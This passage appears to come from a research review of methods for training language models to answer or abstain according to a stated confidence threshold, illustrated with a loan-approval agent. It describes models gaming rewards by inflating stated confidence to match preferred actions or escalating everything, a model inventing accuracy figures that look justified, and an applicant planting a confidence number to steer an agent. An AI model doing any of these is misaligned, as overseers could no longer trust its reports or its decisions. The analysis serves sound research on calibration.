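He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, using software to withhold any RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the target. The table pools all eight question sets. Forced accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly when it may not abstain. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions falls below the target, or zero if the model meets it, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. For a target t, a right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong answer loses t points, and abstaining earns 0. The score is the total per hundred questions, averaged over the same ten targets.

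| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | RLCR with external threshold | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Forced accuracy | 58.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Shortfall, in points | 4.9 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Score | 16.7 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Forced accuracy | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | Shortfall, in points | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Score | 19.5 | 23.6 | 26.1 |

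The score measures usefulness better than the shortfall does, because a model can reduce its shortfall simply by abstaining more. The score doesn't unfairly favor either method, since RLEC's final reward is the score at a single target and RLCR's reward is twice the average score over all targets. At 4B, RLCR with an external threshold scored higher overall and on six of the eight question sets. At 30B, RLEC scored higher overall, but each method scored higher on four sets. Most of RLEC's lead came from two sets of factual questions on which both models did badly.

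RLCR's large shortfall at 4B comes mostly from a scoring convention that counts a method's accuracy as zero at any target where it answers nothing. The 4B model's average shortfall of 9.0 is exactly what a shortfall of 90 points at a target of 0.9 and none at the other nine would produce. The model therefore apparently never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, and met all the other targets on the pooled questions. This would be a problem for a lender with a threshold of 0.9, because the model would escalate every file, but it wouldn't approve bad loans.

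The plots of error rate against coverage for the 30B models were also similar. RLEC was slightly better when the team pooled all questions, and RLCR was slightly better when the team weighted each set equally. RLEC's advantage is that it offers more control. RLCR wrote its confidence to only one decimal place, so moving the external threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would change nothing. RLEC could also reach lower coverage when the target required it.

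### Which changes mattered

Restoring the division by the standard deviation made the abstention rates for different targets overlap again, which strongly supports the diagnosis. The case for raising b gradually is weaker. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, it took about 400 training steps to distinguish them. But both fixed settings ended with a score of 22.2, higher than the gradual schedule's 21.4. He and colleagues preferred the schedule for its slightly higher forced accuracy (57.4% against 57.0% and 57.2%), but they trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

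With b fixed at 1, the model's choices hardly changed with the target, but its score of 19.8 was well above the 16.7 from ordinary training. A model can therefore get about two thirds of RLEC's gain in score by abstaining on doubtful questions while mostly ignoring the target. A test of whether a model follows its prompt needs to measure how its choices change with the target, as well as its score.

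Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) independently got a similar result in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained the larger Qwen3 14B on trivia questions with the b = 1 rewards and no division. Training cut coverage from 79.4% to 27.6% and the error rate on answered questions from 42.9% to 22.1%. But raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 points. It lowered coverage by 2.2 points in a control model trained on the same prompts with a reward that always used 0.75. Terven and colleagues note that when every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards equally, and subtracting the mean cancels the change. The threshold therefore affects training only through groups that mix answers and abstentions.

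Removing the division was therefore necessary in He and colleagues' experiments, but it isn't always enough. Mohamadi and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO when they trained a single model with varying penalties, and that model still moved by only 8 points. Training length could explain part of the difference. Their run lasted 150 steps, while RLEC's lasted nearly 600 with the same number of questions per step, and its targets separated only about halfway through. The prompts also differed. Mohamadi and colleagues' prompts stated the penalty, from which the model had to work out a threshold, while RLEC's stated the threshold directly. No experiment has tested the effects of these two differences separately.

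### Following a target without stating a confidence

RLEC would suit a lender who wants to write "at least 0.75" in the agent's instructions and later raise the threshold to 0.9. But the tests consist of single questions with checkable answers. They don't cover an agent that takes many steps, can search for more information at a price, or finds out months later whether a loan was good.

The model also outputs only an answer or a statement that it isn't sure, so a loan officer who receives an escalated file can't tell whether the agent put its chance of being right at 0.74 or at 0.2. In principle, the officer could run the file again at several targets and note the highest one at which the agent still decides. That would work only if the agent's choices on each file passed Moon's consistency check across thresholds. He et al. report only averages over many questions, and they say they don't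 assume a single hidden confidence behind the model's choices at different targets.

RLEC never rewards a stated confidence number, so we also don't know whether such a number would agree with these choices. A developer could ask the trained model for its confidence, but the answer might be as unrelated to the model's decisions as the stated confidences in RiskEval were.

### Rewarding confidence for being on the right side of a cut-off

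Another approach keeps the stated confidence and trains it for use with a cut-off. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that a model trained with RLCR tends to give many answers the same round number as their confidence. If it states 0.9 for its most confident third of answers and 8% of them are wrong, no cut-off can select a group with an error rate of 5% or less, so a system with that limit has to abstain on every question.

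The method, CARE, compares answers across questions. During training it pools 384 recent answers, sorts them by stated confidence, and, for each of several error rates, finds the cut-off that keeps the most answers without exceeding that rate. A right answer then earns a reward if its confidence is above the cut-off and a penalty if it is below, and the reverse holds for a wrong answer. The reward and penalty grow with the distance from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 and squared distances, a right answer stated at 0.7 earns 0.04 and a right answer stated at 0.3 loses 0.04. Two smaller rewards encourage the model to use a wider variety of numbers, and the rewards for accuracy and a low Brier score remain.

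For Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics, coverage, the share of test questions the system could answer with at most 5% errors, rose from 0.8% under RLCR to 42.4%. After training on HotpotQA, coverage on other subjects rose from 12.3% to 23.6%. Without the cut-off rewards, the 42.4% fell to 16.3%, so the variety of numbers alone doesn't explain the gain. Coverage fell to zero when each cut-off was taken from the 32 answers to a single question. It also fell to zero when thousands of older answers were pooled, because they no longer reflected what the model could do. For the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, coverage rose from 0% to 58.2% on HotpotQA but only to 0.7% on mathematics, and training on HotpotQA reduced coverage on other subjects from 7.8% to 5.0%.

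These coverage figures are optimistic for practical use because Rodriguez and Rohrbach choose each cut-off after seeing which test answers are right. A lender would have to choose the cut-off from past files and hope that new ones are similar.

The lender also couldn't safely set the cut-off at 0.75 just because errors cost four times as much as escalations. If the cut-off is fixed and p is the probability that the model is correct, the expected reward from this part of the method is 2p − 1 times a quantity that rises with the stated confidence. The model maximizes this reward by stating 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and 0 whenever p is below, so the reward is not a proper scoring rule. The Brier term counteracts this by rewarding accurate probabilities, but removing it reduced coverage only slightly. CARE's numbers are therefore better for ranking files than as probabilities, and software outside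 the model still selects which files to escalate.

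## Can supervised fine-tuning teach a model to apply the decision rule?

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to compare a number with a threshold, provided the number appears in the prompt or in the model's own output. It has worked much less well when the model had to judge silently how likely it was to be right. One 2026 experiment gave a model an accuracy figure and trained it to calculate the expected cost of acting. After training, nearly all its decisions were correct. Another 2026 experiment trained a model to answer or abstain according to its own chance of being right, but the model answered fewer questions at a lenient threshold than at a stricter one.

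### Where eight models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took their cases from records of human decisions. Models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether LendingClub would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a MovieLens user would rate higher. Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, for example, that 91% of past applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The model made its prediction, saw that prediction again, and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

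In the basic test, the prompt gave no costs. Every model escalated less as the accuracy in the hint rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
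| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates most cases even when its prediction is certain to be right. The prompt states no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a lender whose errors cost four times as much as an escalation needs a threshold of 75%, and neither a model's size nor its family predicts how far its threshold will be from 75%.

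The researchers also removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a hint as with a hint of 90%, they took its estimate to be 90%. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with an average estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high on groups of Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that a model keeps the same cut-off without the hint, which nobody checked.

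Next, they told two models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation, and tested each model with and without letting it reason first. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

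Qwen3.5-9B used the costs only when it could reason before deciding. Even then, it got about one decision in five wrong, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

### Training on the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on responses that carry out the calculation, with one escalation costing 1. For a loan file with a hint of 60% and an error cost of 4, the training target contains these steps:

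accuracy 60%, so error rate 40%

expected cost of acting = 4 × 0.40 = 1.6

1.6 is above 1, so escalate

With a hint of 91%, the expected cost is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, and the target is to act.

The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, but not film ratings. They used error costs of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50 and four wordings. The researchers then tested the model on all four subjects under three wordings. It made every decision correctly in eleven of the twelve combinations, including all three for films, and 98.3% of decisions correctly in the twelfth. The model had therefore learned a procedure it could apply to a new subject. The test used the same six error costs as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new cost such as 5, though the arithmetic would be no harder.

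Without the hints, accuracy on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still went through the steps, but it made up the accuracy figure it used, usually between 75% and 85%.

The 84% makes this look better than it is. Suppose the model invents an accuracy of 80%. It acts at an error cost of 2, where the expected cost of acting is 0.4, and escalates at an error cost of 8 or more, where the expected cost is at least 1.6. Both choices are right for most cases, whatever their real accuracy. The exact accuracy estimate matters most at an error cost of 4, where the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

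The model's arithmetic stayed correct throughout, so its choices still matched the accuracy figure it had written. A loan officer reading the output would see the calculation and a decision that followed from it, but could not tell that the figure was fabricated.

### Training the choice alone

Moon tried to teach the harder skill to OLMo 3 7B, a model whose weights and training data are public. The method, threshold-conditioned abstention tuning, puts a threshold in the prompt and trains the model to answer or abstain without including a number in its reply.

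To build the targets, Moon first had OLMo answer 3,000 trivia questions under an instruction never to abstain. Discarding abstentions and overlong replies left 2,540 answers, 53% of them right. Moon then measured P(True) for each answer and recalibrated it into an estimate, q, by fitting a rising curve that showed how often answers with a given P(True) were right. The curve for each question was fitted on other questions, so that a question's own result couldn't leak into its estimate.

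Each of the 2,276 training questions appeared with four prompts: one with no rule, one forbidding abstention, one with a threshold of 0.5 and one with a threshold of 0.9. When the prompt gave a threshold, the target was the start of OLMo's own answer if q exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. For a question with q = 0.7, the target was therefore the start of an answer at a threshold of 0.5 and "I don't know" at 0.9.

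Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) build similar targets without an answer key in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* They rank questions by the average log-probability the model gives to the words of its own answer, then train it to say it isn't sure on the lowest-ranked share. But the developer fixes that share at training time, so the user can't change it with a threshold in the prompt.

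The table shows the coverage of Moon's trained models on 1,000 test questions. The second column is the share of questions on which q exceeded the threshold, which is the coverage a model would have if it imitated the training rule perfectly. The third column averages three training runs. The last column comes from a single run that Moon added later, using four thresholds in training.

| Threshold | Training rule | Trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
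|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67.8% | 16.9% | 63.8% |
| 0.4 | 47.0% | not tested | 53.7% |
| 0.5 | 36.4% | 31.5% | 27.2% |
| 0.6 | 26.6% | 3.9% | 18.9% |
| 0.75 | 10.0% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The model trained on two thresholds answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although raising the threshold should never increase the share of questions answered. On 14.6% of questions, it declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. At 0.75, its score was indistinguishable from that of a model that always abstains.

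Training on four thresholds removed nearly all the reversals, which remained on only 0.1% of questions. This version also scored better than always abstaining at the unseen thresholds 0.4 and 0.6, though not at 0.75. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. The test required the model's choices at each unseen threshold to agree better with the training rule for that threshold than with the rule for either neighbouring trained threshold, and they didn't do so at any of the four. This test is stricter than threshold compliance, since a model could follow every threshold using estimates that differ from q.

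### One added line

The trained behavior also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question and left the threshold at 0.75. Coverage rose from 1% to between 93% and 94% in the model trained on two thresholds, and to 93% in the one trained on four. Untrained OLMo answered 97% of questions when given the same line, so adding this harmless request removed almost all of the effect of training on abstention.

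Restating the threshold as a penalty had a similar effect. When a wrong answer lost 1, 3 or 4 points, the model trained on two thresholds answered 32% to 42% of questions, close to untrained OLMo's 40% to 46%. It didn't answer fewer questions as the penalty grew. If a lender reworded its agent's instructions, the agent might behave much as it did before training.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause in a different task. They fine-tuned models to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with prompts that always named the moves up, down, left and right. When later prompts renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, the models kept writing the old words. Scored by the old meanings, the models did about as well as on the original puzzles. They could still solve the puzzle, but they had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during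 training. Randomizing the move names during training largely fixed this.

Moon's threshold instruction was a fixed sentence in which only the number changed, and in the original version the number took only two values. Varying the wording might therefore help, and the four cost wordings used by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju may have contributed to their result. None of these experiments tested whether varied wording helps models apply abstention thresholds.

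Moon's controls suggest that OLMo also learned less about itself than the method was meant to teach. A second copy of OLMo, trained on another model's estimates, chose which questions to answer about as well as the copy trained on OLMo's own. Moon concludes that OLMo learned which questions tend to be hard, but that the results don't show it learned which ones it would get wrong.

### Training the number alone

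Moon also trained OLMo to state q as a percentage after answering, without training the choice. In two of the three runs, the model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. In the third, it stated 30% for 63% of them. A constant 29% was less overconfident than OLMo's original numbers, nearly all close to 100%, but no threshold applied to it could separate good answers from bad ones.

The scoring-rule studies left open whether training a model's stated confidence also changes its choice to answer or abstain. This experiment gives some evidence that it can. In one of the collapsed runs, OLMo answered 30% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 before training and 8% afterwards, although the training examples contained no choice between answering and abstaining. This fits the idea that one internal signal affects both the stated confidence and the choice. But after training, coverage was almost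 the same at a threshold of 0.6 (7%) as at 0.75 (8%), so the model had become more cautious without learning to use the threshold.

The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which stated 14 different confidence values. Its average error against q fell from 10.4 to 7.2 points. With right answers earning 1 point and wrong ones losing 3, applying an external threshold to the trained model's stated confidence earned 0.074 points per question. The model's own choices scored −0.128, so it still didn't make good use of its stated confidence. Its choices had scored −0.054 before training, but this was a single run on 500 questions, so the apparent drop may be noise.

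### Writing down one's own estimate

The experiments on OLMo and Qwen3.5-9B differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating it in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, because they trained models to apply the rule to a number the models themselves produced.

Their cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as credit risk, hospital readmission and machine failure. A model first estimated the probability of an event from the evidence five times, with no mention of costs, and the average became its reference belief. A separate prompt then gave the same evidence with the cost of acting needlessly and the cost of failing to act, which together set the threshold, as in Smolin and Wilder's tests. If unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the threshold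 is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The training target was the model's own reference belief, followed by the action it implied. Short targets contained only the number and the action, while longer ones added reasoning about the evidence and the payoff calculation.

The six models came from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and had 2 to 12 billion parameters. Before training, when asked for only a number and an action, each model gave an action that contradicted its number in a quarter to half of its decisions. Training on short targets reduced these contradictions for every model in every group of test cases. When the targets included the calculation, three of the larger models gave contradictory answers in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions of the stakes.

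For five of the six models trained on short targets, new subjects changed the error rate by no more than 3 points. The models did worse with new descriptions. When training left out a whole class of description, such as bets and trading contracts, models trained on short targets still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions within that class. On left-out classes, three models trained on the calculation did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason step by step.

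A model could also avoid contradictions by changing its stated confidence to suit the action it preferred. Yamin and colleagues therefore measured how far the stated confidence moved once the costs appeared, beyond what random variation would explain. It moved by 16 to 24 percentage points in the untrained models asked for short replies, and by 2 to 12 points after short-target training.

They also trained models to notice a missing cost by replacing the sentence that stated it with an irrelevant one of the same length. Untrained models asked for short replies identified what was missing in 11% to 43% of cases, compared with 85% to 99.7% after training on short targets. Similar training might have stopped Qwen3.5-9B from inventing an accuracy figure. The drawback was that the models trained to spot gaps still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete cases.

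### Why one method worked and the other didn't

The obvious explanation is that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied the probability in the prompt and Moon didn't. Their model could compute the right choice from the prompt, whereas OLMo had to estimate how likely its own answer was to be right. Moon found the same difference in two models that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They responded to the threshold when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. When they had to estimate that probability themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

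The results from Yamin and colleagues narrow this explanation, because they show that a model can learn to apply the rule to its own estimate if it writes the estimate down first. However, the model was estimating events described in the prompt, and judging whether its own answer is right may be harder. The study also tested only whether the actions fitted the estimates, not whether the estimates were accurate, so a model that invented its estimates could still have scored well.

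Reasoning in the targets probably helped too. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, targets that included the calculation worked better than short ones almost everywhere, but even the short ones put the number before the action, unlike Moon's. The benefit of longer targets also varies by model. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) trained models to judge, as people do, when to make an exception to a company policy or other rule. GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points before training, 29.3 after training on yes-or-no decisions and 15.9 after training on people's explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap started at 37.4 points and fell slightly further with yes-or-no decisions, to 16.2, than with explanations, to 21.9.

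Qwen3.5-9B also saw its prediction before deciding whether to escalate, whereas OLMo had to choose at the start of its reply, before it had written an answer to assess. In Moon's comparison with two outside rules, OLMo did almost as well as a rule based on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer, but clearly worse than a rule based on P(True) for the finished answer. Part of OLMo's shortfall may therefore come from having to choose too early.

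The number of training thresholds also matters. Training with four thresholds fixed most of the reversals, though that version also had 50% more training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The additional thresholds didn't change the sensitivity to wording, so the number of thresholds doesn't explain that problem.

The training may work better on models other than OLMo. When Moon gave Qwen2.5 7B the original two-threshold training, it scored +0.088 points per question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054. It also chose better between answering and abstaining when trained on its own estimates than on another model's, as a model with some self-knowledge should. But Qwen2.5 got 68% of the training questions right, and 29.0% of its targets at a threshold of 0.9 were answers. For OLMo that share was 3.3%, so its examples at 0.9 taught it little except to abstain. The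 difference between the two models' results may come from the mix of examples as much as from the models themselves, and it is based on only one run with Qwen2.5.

Silent choices can be trained to some extent, since the reinforcement learning method of He and colleagues got a model's abstentions to follow thresholds across most of the range. For supervised fine-tuning, the most informative experiment is still missing. It would train a model to answer a question, write its own chance of being right, work out the expected cost and then decide, using examples with varied wording and thresholds. The results would depend on the accuracy of the written estimate, because the calculation gives the wrong answer when the estimate is wrong, as happened when Qwen3.5-9B invented its figures.

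## Can a consistency loss tie the number to the action?

A consistency loss penalizes a model whenever its action contradicts its stated confidence. On its own, it would probably fail, because the model can remove the contradiction by changing its stated confidence instead of its action. It could work in combination with other training signals, but no published study appears to have trained a model on such a penalty, so the case for it is theoretical. In the closest experiments, researchers trained agents to act on evidence or trained models to follow edited intermediate results.

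### A penalty for contradiction

Let c be the stated confidence and t the decision threshold. The most direct penalty is

penalty = |c − t| if the model acts when c < t or holds back when c ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

A consistency loss turns the regret that Wang and colleagues measured in RiskEval into a training signal. It needs no answer key because it compares two parts of the model's output, the stated confidence and the action.

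Suppose the threshold t is 0.75, and the loan agent states a confidence c of 0.70 but enters the decision itself. The penalty is t − c, or 0.05. The agent can avoid it by escalating the file, or by writing 0.76 and acting as before. If the agent acts with probability π, the expected penalty is π(t − c) while c is below t. Raising c reduces this at a rate of π, and lowering π reduces it at a rate of t − c. For an agent that acts on 95% of such files, those rates are 0.95 and 0.05, so the loss pushes the agent to inflate the number 19 times as strongly as it pushes it to act less often. How much c and π change also depends on how easily training can shift each of them, but writing a higher number should be easy to learn.

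An agent could also state 1 on every file and decide them all, or state 0 and escalate them all, without ever being penalized. If it knows the threshold, it could choose the action first and then write a number on the matching side, such as 0.76 now and 0.91 after the lender raises the threshold to 0.9. A loan officer would see that the numbers always matched the actions, but couldn't tell from them which files were risky.

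### Keeping the number honest

Adding a Brier score ties the number to outcomes. The lowest total loss then goes to an agent that states the true probability p and acts accordingly. But an agent with a strong habit of acting may settle on something worse. If it always acts and the penalty has weight λ, its expected loss for c below t is, apart from a constant,

(c − p)² + λ(t − c).

This loss is lowest at c = p + λ/2, or at t if that is smaller. With p = 0.60, t = 0.75 and λ = 0.1, the agent states 0.65. With λ at 0.3 or above, it states 0.75, which removes the penalty and any incentive to escalate. If λ is small enough to keep the stated confidence close to p, the penalty gives the agent little incentive to escalate.

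The Brier score also needs a prediction to grade. If the grader marks a missing prediction as wrong, the agent can get a perfect Brier score and no penalty by stating a confidence of 0 and escalating every file without making a prediction. Training therefore has to grade predictions on escalated files too. It also has to keep RLCR's reward for correct predictions, because that reward stops the agent from making wrong predictions on purpose.

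A developer could instead prevent the penalty from training the number. In reinforcement learning, a reward can apply to some tokens and not others. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses this to separate calibration from reasoning, and *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate calibration from the answer. In a consistency loss, the scoring rule would apply only to the number and the penalty only to the action, so the agent would gain nothing by writing 0.76 to excuse a decision. However, one network produces both, so an update meant for the action can still shift the number. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which also trains parts of the output separately, two of the training signals "share parameters but no credit".

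The developer could also have the agent write its confidence before it sees the threshold, so that it can't fit the confidence to the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used a similar order for measurement, collecting confidence before offering the option to abstain. Li and colleagues trained models to write their confidence before answering, in about ten tokens. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5 3B's calibration error fell from 54 to 9 points on mathematics and from 66 to 14 on factual questions. But a number written that early estimates how often the model would succeed on the question, and can't reflect a mistake in the particular answer that follows. A lender would therefore want the agent to state its confidence after making its prediction and before seeing the threshold.

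Writing the number first doesn't guarantee that the model forms its confidence before it chooses. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning to ask for a move. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where they could compare the model's answers with its written reasoning, its preferred move had settled before it committed to one in the text, by a median of 523 tokens. A loan agent that has learned to expect a choice between acting and escalating might likewise lean toward one before writing its number. Withholding the threshold limits this, because an early choice can't account for a threshold the agent hasn't seen.

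The supervised training by Yamin and colleagues comes closest to combining these repairs. Its targets used a probability that the model had given before seeing any costs, so that number could not have been adjusted to suit the action. The trained models' numbers still shifted somewhat when costs appeared, and the shift was two to three times as large on new subjects as on familiar ones. New descriptions of the stakes made the models more likely to contradict their own numbers, but added at most 2 percentage points to the shift.

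Yamin and colleagues included bets and trading contracts among their cases. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of agents in prediction markets, kept the forecaster fixed and used explicit rules to select trades, set their size and limit risk, rather than training the agent to bet in line with its forecasts.

### Agreement without a reward for it

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to stop gathering evidence at the right time. In one game, an object is under one of four cups. On each turn, the agent writes which cups are still possible, then either lifts a cup or names its answer. Untrained models often wrote that several cups were possible and guessed anyway.

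Because the simulator has the rules, it can calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues rewarded each action according to how likely a planner using those probabilities would be to choose it. When two cups remain, lifting one of them scores about 0 and guessing scores −7.42, even if the guess is right. The reward does not depend on the line about which answers are possible, although training adjusts that line along with the action.

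The experiment used three vision-language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model's own line named several answers, untrained models gave an answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, and trained models did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. Trained models were on average 17.1 points more accurate than untrained models that wrote no such line. Writing the line without training added only 3.8 points. The gain came from answering later, with more evidence. At the same level of evidence, trained models were no more accurate.

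Sin and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to act on their own beliefs. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the reward penalized answering on exactly the turns used to calculate them. In games with objects on a table, one trained model also answered on 37% of the turns where the evidence had settled the answer but its line still listed several. Its decision to answer must have depended partly on something that wasn't in the line.

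Rewarding the written line as well as the action made the two agree more closely but did not improve decisions. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL 4B gave an answer when its written line named only one answer. Both versions trained on the same amount of data.

| What the evidence allowed | Action reward only | Action and line rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 83% | 98% |
| Several answers | 44% | 95% |

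With the extra reward, the agent almost always acted as its line implied, even when the line was wrong. Its accuracy on simulated kitchen tasks was 45.8%, compared with 55.5% without the extra reward. A consistency loss would favor this less accurate version. Rewarding the line alone was even worse, leaving accuracy at the untrained level on games like those used in training (24.6% against 24.5%) and lowering it on both other benchmarks.

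### Training on edited numbers

Even if the stated number and the action always agree, one internal signal could be producing both. To make the action depend on the written number, a developer could edit the number before the agent chooses and reward the action that the edited number implies. Suppose the agent is meant to act above a threshold of 0.75 and escalate below it. If it writes 0.60 and the developer changes this to 0.85, the agent now gets the reward for acting. An agent that used only its internal estimate would escalate and get no reward.

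The developer has to balance the edits. If the developer draws the number and the threshold independently and evenly between 0 and 1, an agent can ignore the number, act whenever the threshold is below 0.5, and be right 75% of the time. Showing each file twice at the same threshold, once with a number above it and once with a number below, reduces that agent's success rate to 50%.

*Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) proposes a related penalty, which applies when editing the logic of a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer. If the model acts on a confidence threshold, the training signal also has to specify when the action should stay the same. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, changing the stated confidence from 0.60 to 0.70 should not change the action.

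*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to training on edited numbers. It used four tasks in which a fixed calculation turns an intermediate result into the final answer. In the simplest, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. If the model marks seven items true, the researchers change one to false and ask it to continue from the edited checklist, so it should now give a grade of 6. In the other three tasks, the intermediate results were answers to sub-questions for fact-checking, a query for checking a claim against a table, and a step-by-step trace of a computer program.

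Somov and colleagues then trained two models with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred response followed the edited intermediate result, and the rejected one kept the answer that the original input implied. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B. "Own result" is the share of cases in which the final answer followed from the model's own intermediate result. "Own and edited" is the share in which the answer also followed the edited result.

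| Task | Own result, before training | Own result, after | Own and edited, before | Own and edited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 86% | 52% | 73% |
| Fact-checking | 72% | 93% | 31% | 29% |
| Table claims | 28% | 33% | 19% | 26% |
| Program traces | 55% | 60% | 30% | 37% |

On chemistry grading, among cases where the model followed its own checklist, the share in which it also followed the edited one rose only from 83% to 85%. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from more reliable use of unedited checklists. The same share rose from 68% to 79% on table claims and from 55% to 62% on program traces, but fell from 43% to 31% on fact-checking. Training changed which cases count toward these shares, so they are only a rough guide. The results for Qwen3 8B varied little across three training runs. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 3 points or less on three tasks and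 by 12 points on program traces, where its results varied widely between runs.

Fact-checking is probably the best guide to what would happen with a loan agent. Models can often judge a claim directly from the evidence, and averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist. Training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% without making it follow edits more often. A loan agent can likewise judge the risk directly from the file, regardless of the number in its output.

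A stronger instruction, which told Qwen3 8B to treat the intermediate result as the ultimate truth, raised the combined measure on chemistry grading from 52% to 63% but lowered it on fact-checking from 31% to 21%. When models instead passed the intermediate result to a program that did the calculation, the gap between the two measures shrank to less than 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. Comparing a confidence with a threshold is easier than adding up a checklist, so training on edited numbers might work better than these results suggest.

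### The model's own estimate or any number in the text

Training on edited numbers teaches the agent to follow the number in the text whether or not it is accurate, because the inserted numbers carry no information about the file. As with the sentences that Saxena and Upadhyay inserted, following the number helps only if it is usually accurate. The developer could mix edited and unedited files, using the unedited ones to train the number with a scoring rule and the edited ones to train only the action.

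The agent should also sometimes act on a number that someone else supplies. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's employer has just closed might change the agent's 0.9 to 0.4 and expect it to escalate. But an applicant could also put "confidence: 0.99" in a supporting document. To discourage the agent from following that number, the developer could add irrelevant numbers to the training files and reward the agent for using only the one in its own confidence field. The agent would then act on whatever number was in that field, and anyone able to write there could control its decisions.

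*Agent-BRACE* (2026) ties the action to the stated belief more tightly by using two models. The first writes its beliefs as claims, each labelled with a word for how likely it is, and the second chooses actions from those claims without seeing the history behind them. Reinforcement learning trains the two together, so the first might learn to write whatever prompts a successful action, true or not. *Agent-BRACE* counters this by also rewarding claims that a judge marks correct. Sin and colleagues object that the judge compares the claims with the hidden truth, so a lucky guess earns as much as a claim that the evidence supports.

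Training on edits also removes a possible safeguard for cases where the number and the evidence conflict. If a software error puts 0.95 on a file full of warning signs, an agent that still consulted its own estimate might escalate the file, but this training would penalize that choice. A lender might prefer that the agent report the conflict and send the file to a person. Teaching the agent to do so would require examples in which the decision depends on both the written number and the agent's own estimate.

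## Can the tie be built into the system instead?

Developers can have the surrounding software act on the model's confidence number, without training the model's choices. This guarantees that actions follow the number, which no training method does, but it doesn't make the number accurate. In published tests, such systems often did little better than if they had never answered, because their confidence numbers were inaccurate or rarely high. Other designs leave the decision to the model but change what it sees. One puts uncertainty estimates in the prompt, and another replaces the model's memory of past events with a list of written beliefs.

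### A cut-off outside the model
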